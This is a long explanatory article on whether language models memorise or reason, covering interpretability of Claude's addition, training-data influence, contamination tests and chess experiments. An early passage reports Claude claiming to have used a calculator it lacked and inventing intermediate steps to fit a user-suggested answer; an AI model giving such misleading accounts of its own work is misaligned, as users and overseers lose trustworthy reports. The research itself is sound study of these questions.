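When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and found the same components as before for estimating the sum's rough size and finding its last digit.

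Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns the two skills separately. It learns to explain addition from text written by people, who usually describe carrying. It learns to add because training rewards the right answer, and no text shows it how to do that within its own layers. Claude would probably have given the same explanation whichever method it had used, so the explanation is very weak evidence of which one it was.

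The steps a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. In one test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model. When a user suggested an answer, Claude worked backwards from it and wrote an intermediate result that would produce it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written steps changed to match.

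Claude's written working is sometimes accurate. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found components for the square root of 64, and Claude kept using the right value even when the user suggested a different answer. A reader who sees only the text can't reliably tell accurate working from invented working.

### What changes when the model writes out its steps

Writing out its working can still help a model calculate. The model produces text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Later steps can use a number the model has already written, so it doesn't have to complete the whole calculation in a single pass through its layers.

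Take 4,738 + 2,685, written out from right to left:

1. 8 + 5 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
2. 3 + 8 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
3. 7 + 6 + 1 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
4. 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so write 7. The answer is 7,423.

Each line needs only the sum of two digits, with or without a carried 1. There are 200 such cases, and a model could easily have memorised all of them. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000,000 would have a trillion entries, but those 200 facts and an instruction for moving to the next column are enough to work out the same sums and longer ones. A model may therefore recall the result of each step while following a general procedure.

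Such a chain can still fail on long numbers. If a model gets each column right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get about 94% of six-digit sums right but only about 61% of fifty-digit sums. So a model that is less accurate on longer numbers may still be using a general procedure, but carrying it out imperfectly.

A model can also combine recalled facts without writing out the intermediate step. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates a representation of Texas, then combines it with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When Anthropic replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If Claude had stored only the complete question with its answer, this replacement should not have produced California's capital.

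Models can also pass a sum to a calculator or write code to calculate it, in which case the answer depends on other software as well.

### Tracing answers to training documents

If models learn procedures from their training data, it should be possible to find the documents they learned from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for these documents in a sample of 5 million from the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

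Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in a document's weight during training would alter the probability of a given answer. Retraining the model without each document and comparing the results would also measure influence, but it would be too expensive for millions of documents. As a smaller-scale check, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a set of additional training data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number at random.

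For each model, they ranked the documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for two-step sums, the slope of a line through two points or the solution of a simple equation. The models wrote out their steps. Given (7 − 4) × 7, for example, the smaller model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. The table shows how often the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents.

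| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, Ruis and colleagues also counted an answer as present if its steps appeared in separate documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found some of these steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents ranked below the top 500. The absence of answers from the sample therefore does not fully explain the low percentages.

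The influential documents often showed how to solve the type of problem. For the slope questions, they included program code and textbook exercises with the formula

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁).

Documents containing the procedure were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers were different. This was usually not the case for factual questions. The models also depended less on any single document for mathematical questions than for factual ones.

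Ruis and colleagues also tested questions that had similar wording but needed no calculation. The connection mostly disappeared, which suggests it doesn't arise simply because the questions within a task look alike. Some of it did seem to come from how the documents laid out their steps.

A bigger problem is that the sample contains only a small part of the training data, so the models could depend on rare documents outside it that contain the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, particularly since the documents they found were so clearly relevant, but they cannot rule it out. They also chose types of question that the models already answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle problems at the limit of their ability.

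Their results concern written working and don't show how the model gets from 7 − 4 to 3 within a single step. A document that explains slopes can teach a model which numbers to subtract and divide, but the model may do the subtraction itself using heuristics, rotation or a stored fact.

Other researchers have changed the training data instead of tracing its influence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract, structured data before the usual language, code or mathematics improved the later training in several areas. "Procedural" has a different meaning here, because the abstract data does not explain how to calculate a slope or solve an equation. The result still suggests that a model can learn useful ways of handling information from material that contains none of the facts or answers it will need later.

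## Which tests can separate recall from a general procedure?

Ablation and influence functions require access to a model's parameters, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. They can still learn something about recall by asking questions that a memorised answer would not help with, or by looking for signs that a question was in the training data.

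Several of the studies in this section use GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Most of the models tested came out between 2023 and 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the scores are out of date, but the reasoning behind each test applies to any model.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test questions in the training data. Developers commonly remove training documents that share long runs of words with a test. An outsider can run this check only if the developer has published the data.

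Finding test problems in a model's training data does not prove that its score is inflated. The developers of Llemma, a family of mathematics models with public training data, found a very small number of GSM8K problems in that data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested the same models on new problems of the same kind, and the scores hardly dropped.

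A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because it can miss paraphrased questions and less direct leaks. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the models whose scores dropped most on the new problems, gave the GSM8K questions a fairly low probability, so it had probably not memorised their wording. It was trained with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about the right steps.

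Researchers can also search the training data for fragments smaller than a question. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often each token in a model's written reasoning occurs in the training data alongside other text. Associations with nearby text were often the main source of errors, accounting for up to 67% of wrong tokens. This suggests that a model can go wrong by continuing a familiar phrase in the middle of an otherwise new calculation. However, the method relies on how often words occur together, so it cannot show by itself that the model recalled a particular passage.

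### Asking the model to finish the question

An evaluator who doesn't have the training data can give a model the first part of a test question and ask for the rest. A model that was not trained on the question should rarely reproduce its exact wording.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for recall by giving models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and, from the same partial text, gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completions fell to zero, so a general ability to predict how questions end cannot explain its result on MATH-500.

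The test has the same weaknesses as other tests of verbatim recall. Even for Qwen, the result does not show that the model relies on memory when it receives a complete problem, because it may also be able to solve some of the problems it has memorised.

A related check measures the probability that a model assigns to the text of a test. Zhang and colleagues compared this with how much each model's score fell on new problems and found a modest rank correlation of 0.36. Two versions of the same model, Mixtral-8x22b and Mixtral-8x22b-Instruct, had the lowest and highest probabilities, yet their scores fell by similar amounts. A high probability is therefore a poor guide to how much memorisation has raised a particular model's score.

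Contamination also affected claims about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, usually correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can hardly have learned any from them.

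*Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment with freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved Qwen's performance on these, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. This supports the view that the earlier training had made it easier for Qwen to recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards* offers another explanation, that the training strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to work through problems in code. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, a higher score on MATH-500 is not good evidence that a training method has taught a model to reason.

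### Writing fresh questions of the same kind

Testing a model on new questions avoids having to guess what it has seen. Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, and the researchers kept the set private at first to keep it out of training data.

The comparison only works if the two sets are equally difficult, so they checked this in several ways:

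- A second person solved each of the 2,108 draft problems without seeing the intended answer. The researchers dropped the problems where the two answers differed, which left 1,419.
- They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.
- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new problem and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
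- People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 of the new ones.

Scores were up to about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most versions of Phi and Mistral, two model families, did worse on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. With sets of this size, chance can produce a gap of about three points for a model that scores around 80%, so the largest drops are convincing, but the smallest may not reflect a real difference.

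Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues point out that a drop can occur even if no test questions leaked into the training data. A developer may have trained a model on very similar problems, or picked the version that happened to score best on GSM8K.

The strongest models may show no drop because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models saw it and learned to solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

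Annual exams provide new questions that researchers don't have to write themselves, but their difficulty can change from year to year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Models did worse on the 2025 exam, while human contestants did better. This suggests that the models had seen some of the 2024 problems. The human comparison is useful but imperfect, because different people sat the two exams and a problem that is easier for people may not be easier for a model.

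### What a gap between two scores implies

A simple formula gives an idea of how much memorisation could lie behind a gap. If a model has memorised a share m of the public questions and solves the rest at a rate g, its score on the public test is

score = m + (1 − m)g

The score on fresh questions provides an estimate of g. Rearranging the formula gives

m = (score − g) / (1 − g)

If a model scores 90% on public questions and 60% on fresh ones, m, the estimated share of public questions it has memorised, is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. Out of 100 public questions, it has memorised 75 and solves 15 of the other 25. By the same estimate, it could have solved 45 of the 75 without having memorised them, so memorisation raised its score by 30 points, not 75.

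Gaps of the same size can give very different values of m. If accuracy falls from 56% to 50%, m is 12%, but if it falls from 96% to 90%, m is 60%, because a model that already solves nearly every question has few left on which memory can help.

These estimates depend on the strong assumptions that the model answers every memorised question correctly and has no memory of the fresh ones, and that the public questions it has not memorised are as difficult, on average, as the fresh questions. The formula also treats each question as either fully memorised or entirely new, so it cannot account for a solution template that helps with some variants and not others.

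Unequal difficulty can make the estimate completely wrong. In the table, the two scores stay at 90% and 60%, but the score the model would get on the public questions without memorised answers varies.

| Score on public questions without memory | Implied share memorised |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

In the last row, the fresh questions are harder and the model has memorised nothing. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends as much on their difficulty checks as on the scores.

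### Changing the names and numbers

An evaluator can keep a question's difficulty closer to the original by changing only its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions.

In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the total is $6 + $25 = $31. If the first rate changes to $0.70, a memorised answer of $31 is wrong, but the procedure still gives the correct total, $32.

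The researchers also made the problems longer. One version of the phone call problem lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so the answer is three-quarters of $24, or $18. In another test, they added details that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
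|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drops in the second column of scores are weaker evidence than they look. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so for a model at 87% the usual margin of error is almost 7 points either way. Ivanova and others argued in 2025 that the drops are not statistically significant when compared properly. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions but reject the assumptions. They think someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, so any variation between versions is a sign of fragile reasoning.

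That standard is reasonable for names, but new numbers can make a problem harder. The new versions had more three-digit answers than the originals. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At those rates, the chance of getting four calculations right in a row would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic errors could explain about 2 of Gemma's 8 lost points.

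The test with irrelevant details produced much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. It appears to have followed a solution template in which "but" before a number means subtraction.

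A wrong answer on this test could also come from treating every detail as relevant, since school problems seldom contain useless information. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule this out by first showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail. Accuracy did not recover for most of the models they examined, although some weaker models improved considerably. The test is good evidence that these models matched familiar patterns, but it does not show that they had memorised the answers to GSM8K.

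### Changing the rules

A more demanding test changes a task's rules but keeps its method. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks, including addition in other number bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches 9. When adding 27 and 36, the first column is 7 + 6, which makes one nine with 4 left over, so the 4 is written down and the 1 is carried. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 64. Someone who recalls the base-10 sum will write 63.

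When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked it for the number after a given one in base 9. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of the drop.

Worked examples changed the picture. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent after different numbers of examples.

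| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples cover about 0.3% of them. GPT-4 could not have reached 88.4% by copying answers from the examples. It must have been able to follow a procedure that works in base 9, so its 38.6% score without help is a poor estimate of what it was capable of.

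Changed rules can also make a task harder. A model asked to add in another base might convert the numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back, which gives it more chances to make a mistake than ordinary addition does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always match the difficulty of the original and changed tasks, and that a perfectly objective measure of difficulty may not exist. The test can be too easy if the changed rule is familiar. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and GPT-4, when given no examples, did better in these than in bases 9 and 11.

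The same pattern appeared in programming. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the output of programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%, although it passed 90.9% of simple checks on the new rule. Across most tasks, models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the changed ones, which suggests at least part of their skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together.

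Other researchers have disputed how much such failures show. Critics of earlier work on analogies gave models puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, in which the letter after A might not be B. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that models can solve these puzzles too. As in the base-9 experiment, failure under one set of conditions did not settle whether the model had a more general ability.

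### Making the problem larger

A procedure should keep working as a problem grows, whereas a stored solution fits only one size. Shojaee and colleagues used this idea to test reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They chose four puzzles whose size they could vary, gave most models up to 64,000 tokens and collected 25 attempts per model at each size.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of disks n:

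1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks on top of it, again using the same procedure.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at about eight (255 moves). All the reasoning models' accuracy eventually fell to near zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less working, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not developed general methods for solving such problems.

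Giving the models the procedure in the prompt did not help, even though they then only had to carry out the steps. The collapse is therefore hard to attribute to a missing stored solution. A model may know the method but lose track of the disks. If a model solves 97% of five-disk puzzles and its errors are independent, it makes about one error per thousand moves and should still solve 78% of eight-disk puzzles. A steeper fall means errors become more frequent as the solution gets longer, or the model stops following the procedure.

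*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Lawsen (2025), argues that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write long answers. At about ten tokens per move, the answer grows quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could list the moves for 13 disks, which explains failures at the largest sizes but not at eight or nine disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the list from getting too long. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on the Tower of Hanoi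 and found no shortened answers, which makes Lawsen's suggestion less convincing as a general explanation.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded nearly every time, but he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Their success also may not show reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Training data must contain its solution many times, so a model could write the program from memory without working out the general procedure.

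The reply was clearly right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With six or more pairs, the original test used a boat for three people, which made the puzzle unsolvable, and counted every answer as a failure, so those results should be thrown out. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves.

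Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the model may have managed over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi because it had seen far more examples of that puzzle. Lawsen argues instead that each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many options. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and comparing two puzzles can't show whether a model did worse on one because it had less practice or because the choices were harder.

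Checking each move gives more information than a single score. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model. The model made 22 correct moves, then placed disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and six need 63. The model may have followed the outline of a smaller puzzle, though one attempt cannot establish that.

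Researchers can avoid doubts about the training data by training their own models. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) did so with small models on the same four types of puzzle. In Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the best model solved 97.27% of validation puzzles and 81.00% of out-of-distribution puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, the best scores were 11.11% on validation puzzles and 0% on out-of-distribution puzzles. In a third puzzle, the models scored 1.11%, but the only examples they solved were ones where the starting position was already the solution. A low score can therefore come entirely from trivial cases, and an evaluator should remove these before treating the score as a sign of partial skill.

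### When memorisation and skill grow together

All of these tests mislead an evaluator who treats memorisation and general skill as opposites. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

For example, suppose A says "We are both knights" and B says "A is a knave". A cannot be a knight, because B would then also be a knight and would be lying. So A is a knave and B is a knight. If A instead says "At least one of us is a knave", A must be a knight, because a knave who said this would be telling the truth. B is then the knave, so a small change in wording reverses the answer.

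Their measure of memorisation combines accuracy with performance on altered puzzles like this one:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Here consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. With 90% accuracy and 60% consistency, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. A model that solves every original puzzle but fails every altered version scores 1, and a model that solves nothing scores 0.

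After training, the models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but had much more trouble with altered versions, a clear sign of memorisation. Their accuracy on new puzzles had also improved, so the training had strengthened both recall and a general procedure. The same happened in the small addition networks that memorised thousands of wrong answers and still learned the rule.

The mixture formula shows how easily someone could misread such a result. Suppose a model solves 30% of all puzzles before training. During training, it memorises 80% of the public puzzles, and its success rate on all other puzzles rises to 60%. It then scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% on the public puzzles and 60% on fresh ones. The 32-point gap reveals a lot of memorisation, but the model also solves fresh puzzles twice as often as it did before training.

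Preventing a model from using its memory does not always isolate general skill either. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, tested three models on questions about characters in stories. Accuracy fell by up to 45.2% when they restricted the models' access to word-for-word memory, but performance held up when prompts encouraged selective recall of relevant material. Understanding a story often depends on background knowledge, so a test that suppresses recall may also remove information that a competent reader would use.

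### Tests with faulty answers and problems without known ones

Public tests eventually stop being useful. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix bugs in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, rates it as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

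The auditors found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. They also examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how the auditors chose these problems, that rate does not apply to the other 362.

Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while faulty tests lower it. The two faults can also combine: when a test rejects correct repairs that differ from the original, a model that remembers the original may pass while one that works out a different correct repair fails.

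Truly unsolved problems avoid contamination because there is no answer to memorise. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, uses such problems, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left many open questions. A model that solves one may still have memorised the techniques it combines.

It can be hard to establish that a problem is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful as a literature search but was not new mathematics.

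A verified solution to an open problem can rule out recall of the answer, but readers can't calculate a success rate unless the evaluator also reports how many problems the model attempted. A failure is almost uninformative, since no human expert has solved the problem either. Open problems vary enormously in difficulty, and some may have stayed open because few people tried them. They also lack an answer key, so experts or proof-checking software have to verify each solution.

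## Do language models play chess from memory?

General language models learn chess from the game records, opening guides and forum discussions in their training text. Companies rarely reveal which positions that text contains, so outsiders can't count how many test positions appear in it, the way Ruoss and colleagues did for their chess network. They can still estimate the overlap, because the text almost certainly includes a position that masters have reached thousands of times and almost certainly lacks a board with pieces placed at random.

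### From famous openings to scattered pieces

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions on this basis:

- Common positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million master games. They all come from well-known openings.
- Unusual positions arose after each side had made ten random legal moves from the normal start. The researchers discarded any that were in the database.
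- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row. It had to return the best move and a justification of at most three sentences. Stockfish 17.1 then measured the centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsened the position. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned that value to every illegal move.

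| Model | Illegal: common | Illegal: unusual | Illegal: random | Loss: common | Loss: unusual | Loss: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
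| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The models gave every move in two notations. The GPT rows use the notation that names the start and target squares, and the other rows use standard chess notation. The choice makes little difference. In standard notation, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 11.7 centipawns per move in common positions and 298.8 (roughly the value of a knight) in random ones.

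Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Without substantial reasoning, the GPT models had higher losses than a program that picks moves at random, except for GPT-5 in common positions. That comparison is unfair because the random program chooses only from legal moves, so it never receives the penalty for an illegal one. But when Pleiss and colleagues left out the illegal moves, these models did no better than random choice on the random boards.

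### Missed checks

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should take longer to find a good move in an unfamiliar position but should not make illegal moves more often.

However, the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 3.4% of the unusual positions and 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must get out of it at once, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. Someone who knew how every piece moves but never noticed a check would make almost no illegal moves in the common positions, but could make them in up to 54% of the random ones. Gemini's illegal-move rates were close to that, at 0.2% in the common positions and 51.6% in the random ones.

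Each model made between 57% and 97% of its illegal moves on random boards in positions where it was in check. The share was highest for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others (about two out of 230).

Missed checks explain only part of the rise in illegal moves. In positions without a check, every model still made illegal moves more often on random boards than on unusual ones, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 32.7% to 51.7%. The models that did little reasoning therefore struggled more broadly with unfamiliar boards, while GPT-5 with moderate reasoning struggled mainly with the rule on check. In both cases, knowledge of the rules was less general than near-perfect play in the openings would suggest.

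Claude's figure also includes many answers that contain no move. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and it reached the limit in 200 of the 500 random positions, each time after starting to reason in ordinary text before giving the required output. The prompt had asked for a short answer in a fixed format, so the researchers counted any answer without a legal move as illegal. About 197 of Claude's 360 "illegal moves" on random boards were therefore unfinished answers. Of the finished answers, 54.3% were illegal. This lower figure may not be Claude's true rate either, because it probably started to reason at length in the harder positions.

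A network trained only on chess, built by Mészáros and colleagues, did much better on strange boards, choosing legal moves on 90.2% of the extreme boards it was tested on. But those boards were easier in one respect, because Black had only a king, which cannot give check, so White never had to get out of check. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same positions.

### Familiar positions are also easier

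Pleiss and colleagues define memorisation as accuracy on inputs like those in the training data, and generalisation as accuracy on inputs unlike them. By this definition, good play in a common opening counts as memorisation, however the model chooses its moves. Even a chess engine that calculated every move from scratch would count as memorising the openings.

They measure the gap between the two with a ratio:

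generalisation gap = average loss in unfamiliar positions / average loss in familiar positions

GPT-5's loss in random positions was about 16 times its loss in common positions with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times with moderate reasoning. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model plays equally well in both. Moderate reasoning reduced the loss in all three sets, but it made the model less general by this measure because the loss fell by a larger percentage in common positions (from about 51 to under 12) than in random ones.

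The engine results also show how much the ratio depends on difficulty. The full Leela engine, including its search, had two seconds per position. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns in one set to 53.7 in another. These were probably the common and random sets, which would make its ratio about 14, close to that of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Part of that gap may come from unfamiliarity, since Leela's network also learned from ordinary games. But the engine searches ahead, so missing opening knowledge cannot explain most of its loss on random boards.

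In common openings, even a random legal move loses only about 100 centipawns. On a random board, each side may have an exposed king and several undefended pieces, so one careless move can lose the game. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and difficulty vary together in their test and that they have no human results for comparison. Low-reasoning models were unreliable in strange positions, but the data can't show how much of the decline comes from missing memories.

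Unusual positions are better evidence in this respect, because nearly all the pieces remain and there are few checks. Gemini's loss was still about 15 times higher in them than in common positions. But ten random moves by each side can leave pieces undefended, so these positions are probably harder too.

### Does reasoning mainly amplify memory?

Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 77% in common positions, 85% in unusual ones and 65% in random ones. It also eliminated illegal moves in the unusual positions and cut their rate from 65.0% to 12.4% in the random ones. Better recall does not easily explain these improvements, because the model had almost certainly never seen the random boards.

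Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning acts mainly as an amplifier of memorisation. They divide the percentage improvement by the number of tokens that GPT-5 used:

| Positions | Tokens per position | Reduction in loss | Reduction per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3,426 | 77.2% | 22.5% |
| Unusual | 11,800 | 85.3% | 7.2% |
| Random | 16,953 | 64.7% | 3.8% |

This measure was almost bound to give this result. No reduction can exceed 100%, so even if GPT-5 had used its 16,953 tokens to play every random position perfectly, the gain would have been only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, still below the result for unusual positions. The figures show that strange positions take more work, which would also be true of a system that had memorised nothing.

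In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach chess to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 19,200 puzzle positions, listed the legal moves in the prompt and used the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues to score each answer. Accuracy stopped improving at 25–30%, although the scoring network solves 95.4% of puzzles. Training the models first on 1,000 worked analyses by OpenAI's o3 did not change this limit.

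Hwang and colleagues suspected that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess. They gave the untrained models a position and between one and five moves, then asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0%. The instruction-tuned versions scored 52–54% when choosing the stronger of two moves, which is also little better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has.

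A model might already know how each piece moves but need practice applying that knowledge several moves ahead, so an existing ability need not be a memorised answer. The limit of 25–30% may also partly reflect the small number of training positions, and the models date from 2024. These results therefore give no reason to describe GPT-5's improvement on random boards as recall.

### When the usual move is wrong

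Another test of memory is to keep the ordinary board but change the rules, as Wu and colleagues did with addition in base 9. In atomic chess, each capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any piece on the neighbouring squares except pawns. A player whose king explodes loses. Taking an undefended rook with a queen wins a rook in standard chess, but in atomic chess the player also loses the queen.

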